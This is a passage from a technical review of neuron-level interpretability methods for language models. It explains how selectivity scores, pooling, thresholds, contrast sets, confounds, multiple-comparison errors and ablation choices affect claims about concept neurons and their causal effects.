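| Entropy | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| Deviation | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| Margin | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |

Ablating the same number of random neurons changed accuracy by about half a point or less. So the deviation and margin scores found neurons with a specific effect in all three models, and the firing rate alone did not. In Audio Flamingo 3, the neurons with the highest firing rates had a large effect, but it was equal for every emotion. This is expected, because a score without a contrast set also picks neurons that are active on everything.

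The entropy score does include a contrast, so it probably fails for a different reason, which is that it doesn't account for how often a neuron fires. Setting a neuron to zero can't change much if it almost never fires. A neuron that fires at 0.1% of positions in angry speech and never otherwise has an entropy of 0, the most selective value possible. One that fires at 90% of positions in angry speech and 50% for each of four other emotions has an entropy of 1.58, close to the maximum of 1.61. The deviation score reverses the order, giving the rare neuron 0.0008 and the frequent one 0.32.

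This is evidence that the choice of score affects whether the selected neurons have a causal role. The experiment covers only one kind of task, and all four scores use only firing rates, so it doesn't test the mean difference in activation values.

Fereidouni and colleagues offer broader but less direct evidence. They partly suppressed activations and measured how much more accuracy fell for a target concept than for others. This difference correlated at 0.77 with the Jensen–Shannon score across datasets, models and autoencoders. However, each data point uses the average score of a whole layer, so the correlation doesn't show that neurons with higher scores have larger effects within a layer. It may largely reflect that autoencoder features both score higher and allow more precise edits than the models' own neurons.

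### Pooling

All the sentence-level scores depend on the pooling rule. The earlier imaginary neuron is spiky: it takes the value 10 on the word "law" and 0 elsewhere. A steady neuron might instead take the value 1 at every token of a legal sentence. In a twenty-token sentence with one "law" in the middle, the spiky neuron gets 0.5 from the mean, 10 from the maximum and 0 from the last token. The steady neuron gets 1 from all three. Taking the maximum makes the spiky neuron look ten times as responsive as the steady one, while the other two rules favour the steady one.

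Both the mean and the maximum depend on sentence length. In a sixty-token sentence, the spiky neuron's mean drops from 0.5 to 0.17, although the sentence mentions law just as often. The maximum tends to rise with length, because a longer sentence gives a neuron more chances to activate for an unrelated reason. If that happens at 1% of tokens, it affects 18% of twenty-token sentences and 45% of sixty-token ones. A contrast set of long sentences would then have higher maxima than a concept set of short ones.

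Using only the last token avoids this averaging, and in a model that reads from left to right, it is the only position with access to the whole sentence. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the last token to look for neurons that respond to statements about one of five personality traits, such as extraversion. But the prompt also asks the model to name the trait, so at the last token the model is about to give its answer. A neuron that separates the traits there may help choose the answer word, and might not respond to the same trait in ordinary text.

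Zhao and colleagues pool positions across a whole dataset. They count the positions with a positive activation in all recordings of an emotion and divide by the total number of positions, so longer recordings have more influence.

### Activation thresholds

A firing rate with a threshold of zero counts an activation of 0.01 the same as an activation of 10. Neuron B's entropy score therefore indicates no selectivity, even though its activations separate the two sets perfectly. With a threshold of 0.5, B would have a firing rate of 100% on the concept set and 0% on the contrast set.

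A single threshold for all neurons also favours neurons with large activations. The usual remedy is to count each neuron as active on a fixed share of inputs, those where its activation is highest. This removes the effect of scale but limits the IoU a neuron can reach. If every neuron is active on 1% of sentences and the concept occurs in 10% of them, even a neuron that is active only on sentences containing the concept can't score above 0.1. For a concept that occurs in 1% of sentences, the maximum is 1. So an IoU of 0.1 may be excellent for one concept and poor for another.

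Some studies also exclude neurons that are rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues leave an autoencoder feature out of their interventions on a concept if it is active on fewer than 10% of the inputs with that concept. Neuron A would just pass this cut-off. The rule would exclude a feature that responded only to contract law and was active on 9% of legal sentences, even if it detected contract law reliably.

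### The length of the list

After scoring the neurons, a researcher has to decide how many to call selective. A fixed score cut-off can return any number of neurons, including none. Taking the top k always returns k neurons, even for a concept that the model doesn't represent.

Cut-offs vary widely. *Psychological Concept Neurons* uses the top 1,000 units per trait to find which layers they are in, the top 10% to measure how much the traits overlap, and the top 30% for its interventions. In Llama-3-8B, its main model, 1,000 units are about 0.2% of the feed-forward neurons. So results about where the "concept neurons" are and results about what they do may concern very different sets of neurons.

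AURA, an intervention method from 2024, selects every neuron with an area under the ROC curve above 0.5. That is chance level, so about half of all irrelevant neurons would pass. However, AURA dampens each neuron in proportion to its score, so a neuron just above the cut-off hardly changes, and the exact cut-off matters much less.

When Zhao and colleagues lengthened the list to ablate a larger share of neurons, accuracy on the target emotion fell further, but accuracy on the other emotions fell too. They chose 0.5% of neurons as a compromise. The number of recordings used to compute the scores mattered less, because the effects levelled off after a fairly small number of correctly answered examples per emotion.

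The number of concepts per unit barely affected Na and colleagues' results either, but those results were averages over all units, and averages can stay the same even if individual units move up or down the ranking.

The cut-off more clearly affects how many neurons different concepts appear to share. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 neurons with the highest mean activation for each of DBpedia's 14 classes of encyclopedia entry. About 9% of those neurons were on all 14 lists. In an earlier version of the paper with the same title, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025) took the top 50 instead and found that nearly 12% were on all 14.

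Oddly, the shorter lists overlap more, even though the overlap between random lists grows with their length. This is probably because the neurons at the very top of every list are highly active on all text. The ranking uses mean activation without subtracting a contrast average, so it doesn't separate these neurons from ones that respond to several particular concepts.

*Psychological Concept Neurons* finds the opposite pattern, with its five lists overlapping far less than random lists would. This is partly because it uses average precision, with statements about the other four traits as the contrast set. A unit that ranks statements about extraversion at the top must rank the rest lower, so it is unlikely to score well for another trait. The models and concepts also differ, but the two kinds of score would tend to produce opposite results even on the same model.

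The last choice is whether to rank neurons within each layer or across the whole model. Sajjad and colleagues note that the variance of activations differs greatly between layers, so a plain mean difference computed over the whole model tends to favour layers with large activations. They recommend rescaling every neuron to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before probing. A mean difference computed from these rescaled activations is a kind of standardised difference.

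Ranking neurons within each layer selects some from every layer, but hides any concentration of selective neurons in particular layers. Zhao and colleagues ranked neurons across the whole model and found emotion neurons mostly in the first layer, layers 6 to 8 and layers 19 to 22. Random neurons used for comparison should ideally come from the same layers as the selected neurons, because ablation may do more damage in some layers than in others. Zhao and colleagues drew their random neurons from the whole model, but report that matching the layers made little difference in a pilot.

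### Neurons that respond to several concepts

Many neurons are polysemantic (they respond to several unrelated concepts), and a single threshold works poorly for them. Suppose a neuron's activation is always close to 2 on news about sport, 5 on business and 8 on technology, and that the three topics are equally common. Any threshold low enough to include business also includes technology. The mean difference for business is 5 − (2 + 8)/2 = 0 and the ROC area is 0.5, so by both scores the neuron appears unrelated to business. Yet an activation between 4 and 6 always identifies a business story. The Jensen–Shannon distance detects this relationship because it compares the distributions, whether or not the concept has the highest activations.

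Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, propose a method called NeuronLens that assigns concepts to ranges of activation. For each neuron and concept, it computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the activations on inputs with the concept, and attributes to the concept the range

[μ − τσ, μ + τσ]

They set τ to 2.5 in their experiments, which gives a range covering about 99% of a normal distribution. To suppress a concept, they set a neuron to zero only when its activation falls within that range.

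They first show why whole neurons are a poor unit. They listed the 30% of GPT-2's neurons with the highest activations for positive film reviews, and did the same for negative reviews. The two lists overlapped by more than 60%, whereas random lists of that length would share 30% of their neurons. They also show that a neuron's activations for any one concept are roughly normally distributed. In one neuron of Llama-3.2-3B, typical technology stories produced activations near the middle of the technology range, stories that mixed technology with business produced activations near the top, and stories with elements of sport or world news produced activations near the bottom.

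Even if a neuron's activations are normally distributed for each concept, the distributions may not be far apart. Haider and colleagues report limited overlap for the neurons with the highest activations but much more for the rest. The Jensen–Shannon scores from Fereidouni and colleagues, several of whom also worked on NeuronLens, suggest that the typical neuron separates concepts poorly. Gemma's own neurons average 0.37 on news topics, a score at which one activation provides only 13% of the information needed to identify the topic.

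The width of the range then becomes another cut-off that affects the result. If another concept's activations have the same standard deviation as the target's and a mean one standard deviation away, 93% of them fall within the target's range. The share is 69% at two standard deviations and 31% at three. A smaller τ would leave more of the other concept's activations outside the range, but also more of the target's.

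Using ranges improved the interventions, but only partly. On news topics in GPT-2, setting half of the neurons to zero lowered accuracy by 87 points on the target topic and 16 points on the other topics. Zeroing the same neurons only within the target's range lowered accuracy by 85 points on the target and 6 on the others. But the model's confidence in the correct answer for the other topics fell more with ranges (22 points) than without them (16 points). In Llama-3.2-3B, where the researchers selected 30% of the neurons, ranges reduced the damage to the other topics from 66 points to 48, so the intervention was still far from specific to one topic.

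## How the choice of sentences changes the score

Every score described so far compares a neuron's activations on two sets of sentences. These sets nearly always differ in more than the concept, so the score also includes the neuron's response to the other differences.

Suppose a neuron takes the value 2 on formal text and 0 on informal text, regardless of topic. A researcher tests its selectivity for law, using a concept set in which 90% of the sentences are formal and a contrast set of everyday web text in which only 10% are. The neuron averages 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 on the concept set and 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 on the contrast set. Its score is the difference, 1.6, out of a possible 2, so it appears fairly selective for law. If both sets had the same share of formal sentences, it would score 0.

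### Confounds and matching

Register (how formal the text is) is a confound in this example. If a property raises a neuron's activation by c, and the shares of sentences with that property are q₊ in the concept set and q₋ in the contrast set, the property adds

c · (q₊ − q₋)

to the mean difference, provided the effects simply add up. A confound therefore matters only if the neuron responds to it and the two sets contain different amounts of it.

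A confound can also hide a real response. If a neuron's activation rises by 1 for legal content and by 2 for informal text, then on the same sentences as before it averages 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 on the concept set and 1.8 on the contrast set. Its score for law is therefore 1.2 − 1.8 = −0.6.

Researchers usually correct for a difference in formality between the two sets by matching. They can collect sentences so that both sets have the same mix of formal and informal ones, or compute the score separately for formal and informal sentences and average the two results. The second method works on existing data, but the adjusted score can depend heavily on a few sentences. For example, if 45 of 50 legal sentences are formal and 45 of 50 non-legal sentences are informal, it depends heavily on the remaining ten. If every legal sentence were formal and every non-legal sentence informal, no calculation could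 separate the two properties.

Topic is probably the most common confound. Past-tense sentences come disproportionately from history and fiction, and present-tense sentences from instructions and product descriptions, so a neuron that responds to stories may get a high score for past tense. Sentence length also affects the score because of pooling, as the previous section explained. Token position matters because many concepts usually appear in a particular part of the sentence. For instance, question words tend to come first, so a neuron that is always active at the start of a text would get a high score for them under any scoring rule that uses the activation at the word itself.

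The score can also mislead when one word dominates the concept set. Suppose a neuron takes the value 4 on "France" and 0 on every other word. If "France" makes up half of the country names in a corpus, the neuron scores 2.0 for country names. Averaging over the mentions of each country first, and then over 50 countries, reduces the score to 0.08.

However, matching the two sets too closely can hide a neuron's selectivity. Legal writing is formal and uses words like "plaintiff" partly because it is legal. Matching the sets on register, vocabulary and sentence structure would remove most of what makes a text legal, so a neuron that detects legal text well might score close to 0. Which properties to match depends on what the researcher means by the concept.

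### What the contrast set leaves in

The contrast set determines which explanations a score can rule out. Suppose the concept set consists of formal legal sentences that contain the word "court", and three neurons each take the value 2 on the one thing they respond to and 0 otherwise. Their mean-difference scores depend on what the researcher compares the legal sentences with:

| Contrast set | Formality neuron | "Court" neuron | Law neuron |
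|---|---|---|---|
| Casual chat | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Formal news about the economy | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Formal tennis reports that contain "court" | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Only the last contrast set singles out the law neuron. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* uses this kind of contrast for the two senses of "bank".

Neuroscientists design their comparisons in the same way. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) measures how selective a small brain region is for language by subtracting its response to strings of non-words, such as "REDENTION ZOOD", from its response to English sentences. The non-words look like text, so the subtraction removes the response to seeing letters on a screen. The difference still includes the response to everything else that sentences have and non-words lack, including grammar and word meanings.

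A badly chosen contrast set can also undo the benefit of a control. Na and colleagues compared their repeated texts with ordinary sentences. The objection from Sajjad and colleagues applies because the two sets differed completely in repetition. A unit that averages 3 on any repetitive text and 0.5 on ordinary text would have a difference of 2.5 for every concept tested. Repeating other phrases in the contrast set would fix this by bringing that unit's score down to 0.

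### Minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in only a word or two, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". Topic, register and length are the same in both, or very nearly, so their effects on the neuron's activation cancel when the two sentences are compared.

*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* applies this design to the language model Qwen3. The pairs come from BLiMP, which tests English grammar, and COMPS, which tests knowledge of what things are like. The study takes each neuron's activation at the last token of both sentences and computes a correlation-based score for how reliably the neuron separates the acceptable sentence from the unacceptable one. The average score per layer peaks in the early layers for syntax and word forms, and in the middle to late layers for conceptual knowledge and for phenomena that involve both grammar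 and meaning.

Minimal pairs still differ in something besides the concept, because some word has to change. In the example above, only the ungrammatical sentence has an "-s" on the verb, so a neuron that responds to "-s" would distinguish the two sentences. Adding the reverse case, "The cat sleeps" and "The cat sleep", removes this confound.

Other confounds are harder to remove. An ungrammatical sentence usually contains a word to which the model assigns low probability. A neuron that responds to any low-probability word could separate pairs in many grammatical tests without responding specifically to grammar. If the score uses only the last token and the changed word comes last, the score compares the neuron's activations on two different tokens, and part of the difference may just reflect those tokens.

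The method also suits some concepts better than others. Changing one letter can make a sentence ungrammatical, but changing the topic of a sentence about contract law requires changing more than one word.

Minimal-pair benchmarks also cover a narrow range of sentences because they are built from templates. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) argues that a template fixes every property around the target concept through choices that nobody states. Drawing from the template again gives the same prompts, so the researcher can't measure how much the score depends on those choices. In text sampled from a corpus, nothing around the target concept is controlled.

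Wilam's alternative is to generate the prompts and let their surroundings vary at known rates. He studies a 1.5-billion-parameter code model, OpenCoder, and his concepts are elements of the Python programming language, such as the "for" loop. Each concept gets two sets of prompts:

- **Set A** contains the element in its normal role, such as a "for" that starts a loop.
- **Set B** contains the same token in another role, for example inside a comment or a piece of quoted text.

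Names, nesting, length and neighbouring code vary in both sets at rates measured in about 253,000 public Python files. Wilam measures each neuron's activation at the target's first token, subtracts the mean on B from the mean on A, and divides the difference by the neuron's normal spread on ordinary code at the same kind of position. A neuron that responds to the token "for" wherever it appears gets a score near 0.

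He then generates each set again with new surrounding text and measures how far the scores of all the neurons, taken together, move. He uses this distance as his unit of noise. Changing the proportions of the different kinds of surrounding text, while keeping the concept the same, moved the scores by a median of 2.34 units. The mixture of surrounding text, which most studies never describe, therefore had a larger effect than drawing new prompts from the same mixture.

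The comparison probably exaggerates how much the mixture matters, because the two draws share the same basic code snippets and so leave out part of the noise. For compound statements, the neighbouring code also differed between A and B. Python is an unusually easy case because its grammar defines exactly what counts as a loop, and no comparable set of rules exists for legal text.

### Sampling error and the search through many neurons

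Even with perfect matching, a score varies with the particular sentences that happen to be in each set. If a neuron's activations have standard deviation σ within both sets, the standard error of the mean difference is

σ · √(1/n₊ + 1/n₋)

where n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of sentences. With 50 in each set, this comes to 0.2σ. A neuron that ignores the concept will usually score between −0.4σ and 0.4σ, which is small enough not to mislead anyone who tests one neuron.

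Searching through many neurons can turn up sizeable scores by chance. The largest of 100,000 independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 4.4 standard deviations above the mean. So among 100,000 independent neurons that all ignore the concept, the best one should score about 4.4 × 0.2 = 0.88σ, and the top hundred would average about 0.67σ. A researcher who looked only at those hundred neurons would have no sign that their scores arose by chance.

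Using more sentences greatly lowers the highest score that an irrelevant neuron reaches by chance, to about 0.28σ with 500 sentences per set and about 0.09σ with 5,000. The number of neurons matters much less. Increasing it from 100,000 to the 307,200 in GPT-2 XL raises the best score only from 0.88σ to 0.93σ. Real neurons are correlated with one another, so the search is somewhat less likely to produce a misleadingly high score than this calculation suggests.

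*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a well-known case of the same problem in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it did not correct for the number of places tested. The paper repeats the exercise on a BERT model with random weights, using 300 sentences from film reviews. When the model's activations were averaged over each sentence, some directions in them correlated with sentiment at the usual 5% significance level, although the model had never been trained.

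A correction for multiple comparisons deals with this case. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 100,000 neurons and 50 sentences per set, a neuron needs a score of about 1.0σ to count as significant, slightly above the score expected of the best irrelevant neuron.

A more informative remedy is to select neurons on one half of the sentences and report their scores on the other half. With 25 sentences per set in each half, the best irrelevant neuron would score about 1.24σ on the first half and about 0, give or take 0.28σ, on the second.

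The split also corrects the scores of neurons that do respond to the concept. If a group of neurons has a true difference of 0.5σ and the cut-off is 0.9σ, with 50 sentences per set, only about 2% of them would pass. Those neurons would have an average score of 0.97σ, because they pass only when chance raises their scores. On new sentences, their average would fall to 0.5σ.

A random split does not remove confounds. The formality neuron would score about 1.6 for law in both halves, since the legal sentences in both are mostly formal. Sentences from the same document should stay in the same half, or a neuron that responds to one long court case could score high in both. For a concept such as personal names, it makes sense to put different names in each half, since the features that dominate on one set of names may not dominate on another.

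Wilam shuffles the labels of sets A and B and recomputes the scores, and he also compares two halves of the same set. Neither comparison contains a real difference in the concept. He interprets the scores only if the overall response in the real comparison exceeds at least 95% of the responses in these comparisons.

A network with random weights provides another baseline. Positive and negative reviews use different words, and even an untrained network turns different words into different activations. Some of its neurons will therefore have a real difference between the two sets, one that persists after corrections and on new data. This means a selectivity score can be statistically sound without reflecting anything the model has learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes these as the harder cases, where effects are large compared with chance but not compared with a randomised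 network.

### Rare phrases

Sampling error is larger for concepts with fewer sentences, so a search for the concept that best fits a neuron will favour those concepts. This is why Na and colleagues stopped choosing concepts by selectivity score. A long phrase from one of a unit's top ten sentences might appear nowhere else in the training data. Its mean activation was then the activation of that single sentence, which was among the highest in the corpus because that is how the phrase was chosen.

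Suppose a unit has an activation of 9 on one sentence. The whole sentence is a candidate concept, and its mean activation is 9 because it occurs only once. The word "law" occurs in that sentence and 3,000 others, and the unit's mean activation over all of them is 4. The whole sentence therefore scores higher than "law", even if the unit responds only to "law".

Pointwise mutual information, a standard measure of association, had the same bias. It ranks phrases by how much more common they are in a unit's top sentences than in the corpus. A phrase that occurs in one of the ten top sentences and nowhere else in a corpus of a million is 100,000 times as common in the top sentences, while a word that occurs in five of the ten and in 1% of the corpus is only 50 times as common. Na and colleagues noticed the problem because the measure favored long phrases even in the earliest layers, where the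 filters cover too few characters to span one.

They note that a very large corpus would reduce the error, but no practical corpus contains every candidate phrase often enough. Their repeated texts avoid this problem. A researcher who prefers natural sentences could instead require each phrase to occur a minimum number of times. With 50 occurrences, the standard error of a phrase's mean is about a seventh of what it is with one.

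### One neuron in four corpora

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how far a neuron's apparent meaning can depend on the corpus. It looked at the sentences that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs. In one set of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences about events that began with a date. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of coats, pockets and briefcases.

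To see how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences, each set drawn from one of four corpora. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from, but not whether it held the ten sentences that activated a neuron most or ten random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets and in 14% of the random sets. The patterns changed with the corpus, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four.

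Random directions in the activation space did as well as neurons, with patterns in 82% of their top-ten lists. This fits Barez and colleagues' point that individual dimensions have no special status in the residual stream, where these "neurons" are located.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain the illusion mainly by geometry. Each of the four corpora occupies its own region of the activation space, and a simple classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. Similar sentences lie close together within a region, so the sentences furthest out in any direction are likely to be neighbours with something in common, even if the direction itself has no meaning. Unusual sentences also contribute to the illusion. The most isolated 1% of the Quora sentences filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists, although the illusion persisted after the researchers removed them.

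The top-ten method has no contrast set, so these results don't directly concern the mean difference. Another experiment in the paper is more relevant to it. The researchers sorted the sentences of each corpus into five groups by a neuron's activation, then checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent from one group to the next. Chance would produce such a trend in 1.7% of cases. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in each of the four corpora.

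Roughly one in fourteen of the relationships found in a single corpus in BERT's last layer held in all four corpora. Chance would almost never produce a steady trend in four corpora at once, and the researchers conclude that some directions do have a consistent meaning. The test is also strict, since one group out of order in one corpus counts as a failure. But a score computed on one corpus is evidence about that corpus, and the relationship it measures may not hold in others.

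*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion. The neurons it studies each promote one particular next token, which makes them more likely to behave consistently. It also uses the Pile, a mixture of many text collections, and the top prompts in its sets came from at least two of these collections. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation only in one kind of text.

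### Evidence from newer models

The list of "expert neurons" for a concept also depends partly on the language of the sentences used to score them. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) used average precision to score the neurons of BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, for the same concepts in different languages, then correlated the scores between languages. The correlations showed a strong but not absolute divide between languages written in the Latin script and the rest.

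Sparse autoencoder features have similar problems. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) tested features on small samples of new text. Many behaved as their labels suggested, including one for regret, mourning and sadness, but many others did not activate on the text their labels described.

A LessWrong post, *An examination of the effect of model size on interpretability*, compared texts that treat the same topic in different forms. The features most selective for each form scored very high, with an average standardised difference of 5.1 in GPT-2 Small and 7.2 in the much larger Gemma 2 9B. But two texts on the same topic shared few of these features. The average overlap (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.15 and 0.18 respectively, and about a third of the 19 pairs shared none. This is a small study by one person, but it illustrates how a feature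 can score very high because of a text's wording rather than its topic.

*ExpertLens* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence on the other side. It identifies the neurons responsible for a concept such as "cat" with a method from research on steering models, then uses them to study how the model organises concepts. It reports that the resulting representations are stable across models and datasets. They also match human judgements about concepts as closely as different people's judgements match each other, and more closely than word embeddings or sparse autoencoder features do.

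This is compatible with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found. Neuron 221 of one model has no counterpart in another, so stability across models must be about the relations between concepts. For example, the neurons for "cat" might always overlap more with those for "dog" than with those for "car". This pattern can persist even if many of the neurons selected for each concept change. Fedzechkina and colleagues also start from a concept and look for its neurons, whereas the BERT experiment started from a neuron and looked for its meaning. A neuron could respond to questions about songs in every corpus that contains them and still respond most strongly to dates in Wikipedia, where such questions hardly occur.

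Their result makes it less likely that selectivity scores mostly reflect chance features of one dataset. It is weaker evidence against confounds, because a confound can also persist across datasets. Legal text is more formal than everyday text in almost any corpus, so the formality neuron would still score high for law on a new dataset.

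## Why selectivity and causal effect can come apart

A selectivity score depends only on how a neuron's activation varies with the concept, but the neuron's effect on the output also depends on what the rest of the network does with that activation. In the simplest networks, the effect is the mean-difference score multiplied by a weight, so a neuron with a high score has no effect if its weight is zero.

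### Defining the effect

Let Y(x) be some measure of a model's output on sentence x. Let Y(x; a = r) be the same measure when an experimenter holds the neuron's activation at a reference value r and lets the rest of the network run as usual. The causal effect of the neuron's normal activity is the average change:

E = average over sentences of [Y(x) − Y(x; a = r)]

If E is positive, the neuron's normal activity raises Y.

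Y is often based on logits, the numbers that a language model computes for each possible next token before converting them into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit means little. Researchers therefore use the difference between two logits, or between one logit and the average of all logits. For law, Y could be the average logit of a list of legal words minus the average logit of a list of medical words.

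Averaging can hide effects that go in opposite directions. A neuron that raises Y by 1 on half of the sentences and lowers it by 1 on the other half has an average effect of 0.

*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect from its direct effect. To measure the total effect, the experimenter changes the component and lets everything after it respond. To measure the direct effect, the experimenter changes the component but holds all the others at their normal outputs, so that only the component's own addition to the residual stream changes.

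A neuron's direct effect on a token's logit is easy to compute. The logit is the dot product of the final residual stream and a fixed vector u for that token, so a neuron with activation a and output vector v adds a · (v · u), apart from a final rescaling. But the direct effect can leave out most of what a neuron does. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect, because those layers affect the output through later ones.

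### Choosing the reference value

The simplest reference value is zero. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) compares it with three others: the neuron's mean over a dataset, its activation on some other input (resampling), and its most common value. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) introduces another option, a constant chosen to minimize the model's error.

Zero can be far outside a neuron's normal range, so setting the neuron to zero can give the later layers an input unlike any they were trained on. For example, if a neuron's activation was always between 4 and 6 during training, the later layers always received at least four times its output vector as part of their input. Some of the damage from setting it to zero may come from the unfamiliar input. *Circuit Breaking* (2023) makes the same point and notes that an unusual zero can itself act as a strong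 signal.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a way to calculate how strong that signal is. They use pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differ in a single fact. Let a be the neuron's activation on one statement, a′ its activation on the partner, and m the midpoint between them. The "dose" of a reference value r is

λ = 2(m − r) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 sets the neuron to its normal activation, and a dose of −1 sets it to its activation on the partner statement. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint between the two, which favours neither statement.

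Suppose the neuron takes the value 6 on the true statement and 4 on the false one. Setting it to 5, the midpoint, gives a dose of 0. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −5 on the true statement and 5 on the false one, because in both cases the activation is five times as far below the midpoint as it normally is on the false statement. An experimenter who zeroes the neuron to remove its signal therefore forces it to an extreme value instead.

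Using the mean avoids this problem, but the result depends on which sentences are averaged. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean and resample ablation delete only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a neuron averages 2.0 on legal sentences and 0.2 on others, replacing its activation with the average over legal sentences leaves the signal for law in place, so the average has to include sentences without the concept.

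The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. If a neuron is at 0 on half of all sentences and at 10 on the rest, its mean is 5. Resampling uses only values that occur, but the result varies from draw to draw, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 alternative prompts.

Setting a neuron's activation to its mean can do more damage than setting it to zero. This happened in the image networks that Morcos and colleagues studied, probably because the units were often at or near zero anyway. Since no reference value is right for every neuron, a result is more convincing if it holds for several. For this reason, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), which uses zero in its main experiments, repeats them with the mean.

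### Necessity, sufficiency and specific effect

A neuron is necessary for a concept-related output if the output disappears when the experimenter removes the neuron's signal. It is sufficient if the output appears on a sentence without the concept when the experimenter sets the neuron to the activation it has when the concept is present. If either of two switches can turn on a lamp, each switch is sufficient but neither is necessary, while the lamp's fuse is necessary but not sufficient. In a neural network, both properties are matters of degree, because an intervention usually weakens or strengthens an output rather than removing or creating it.

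Neither high selectivity for a concept nor a causal effect on outputs related to it implies that a neuron affects only those outputs. Disabling a neuron selective for legal text may also change the model's predictions on other text, so an experimenter has to measure those too, for example on medical and everyday text.

Ablating almost any group of neurons changes the output somewhat, so experimenters compare the selected neurons with random ones. The random neurons should match the selected ones in number and layer, and also in how strongly the ablation disturbs the residual stream. For one neuron, the size of that disturbance is

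|a − r| · (length of v)

The plain mean difference favours neurons with large activations, so the random neurons may have activations only a tenth as large as those of the selected neurons. Ablating the random neurons will then do less damage, even if the selected neurons have nothing to do with the concept.

A matched control can show that the selected neurons matter more than their size would suggest, but they might be equally important for everything else. Showing that they matter specifically for the concept requires the comparison with other outputs.

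### Selectivity times weight

Suppose a neuron feeds an output y through a single weight w, and the rest of y doesn't depend on the neuron:

y = w · a + rest

On average the neuron contributes w · μ₊ to the output on the concept set and w · μ₋ on the contrast set. The difference between these contributions is

w · μ₊ − w · μ₋ = w · (μ₊ − μ₋) = w · D

where D is the mean-difference score. The neuron's concept-related contribution is therefore its score times its weight.

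Ablation gives the same result. Holding the neuron at r lowers y by w · (μ₊ − r) on the concept set and by w · (μ₋ − r) on the contrast set. Subtracting the second effect from the first cancels r and again leaves w · D. In a linear network, the choice between ablating to zero and ablating to the mean therefore changes how much y drops on each set, but not how much more it drops on the concept set.

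A neuron with a higher score can contribute less than one with a lower score if its weight is smaller. For example, a neuron with a score of 2 and a weight of 0.1 contributes 0.2, while one with a score of 0.5 and a weight of 3 contributes 1.5. If the weight is negative, a neuron that is highly active on legal text makes legal words less likely.

In this linear setting, a score of 0 guarantees that the neuron's contribution doesn't differ between the two sets on average. A high score guarantees nothing, but among neurons with weights of similar size, those with higher scores do have larger effects. This makes the score a reasonable way to choose candidates for an experiment. (Range-normalised selectivity is less suitable, because it has to be multiplied by the neuron's range as well as its weight to give the effect.)

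A neuron can be highly selective and also have a large causal effect. Ahmad and colleagues studied four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and found one or two neurons in each that had a large effect on whether the model judged a statement true or false. The researchers had first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true from false statements most sharply. Replacing those activations with the ones from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the model's margin in favour of the correct answer.

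### Ranking neurons by estimated effect

Most networks aren't linear, but for small changes a similar product still holds. The gradient g of the output measure with respect to a neuron is the rate at which the output changes as the neuron's activation changes. To a first approximation, the effect of the neuron's normal activity is

E ≈ average over sentences of [(a − r) · g]

The gradient takes the place of the weight and can differ from sentence to sentence. Backpropagation computes it for all neurons at once, whereas ablating GPT-2 XL's neurons one at a time would take 307,200 runs per sentence.

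Estimating a neuron's effect requires multiplying its activation by its gradient on each sentence before averaging. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on legal sentences and 0 on an equal number of others, while its gradient is 0 on the legal sentences and 3 on the others. Its average activation is 1 and its average gradient is 1.5, so multiplying the averages gives an estimated effect of 1.5 relative to zero. But the product is 0 on every sentence, because the neuron is active only where the output doesn't depend on it.

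The language-neuron ranking described earlier uses this formula when it multiplies activation by gradient. A still experimental variant compares two nearly identical prompts and multiplies the difference in a neuron's activation by the gradient. In a linear network, averaging this product over many pairs would give exactly w · D, so the method combines selectivity with an estimate of how much the output depends on the neuron.

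When neurons are ranked by estimated effect, those at the top should have large effects even if they have nothing in common. Their large effects therefore aren't strong evidence that they represent a concept. Convincing evidence would require a further successful prediction, such as how the same neurons behave on new prompts.

The estimate also fails for large changes. If an output rises with a neuron's activation up to 1 and then stays flat, the gradient at an activation of 10 is 0, but setting the activation to zero lowers the output by 1.

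Adding up estimates for several neurons introduces another error. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on pairs of attention heads and pairs of feed-forward layers in GPT-2 small. The joint effect on their measures of gender bias often differed from the sum of the separate effects, so they searched for a whole set of components at once. In GPT-2 medium, sets found this way had larger effects than sets of the components that ranked highest individually.

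### NEAT and its three tests

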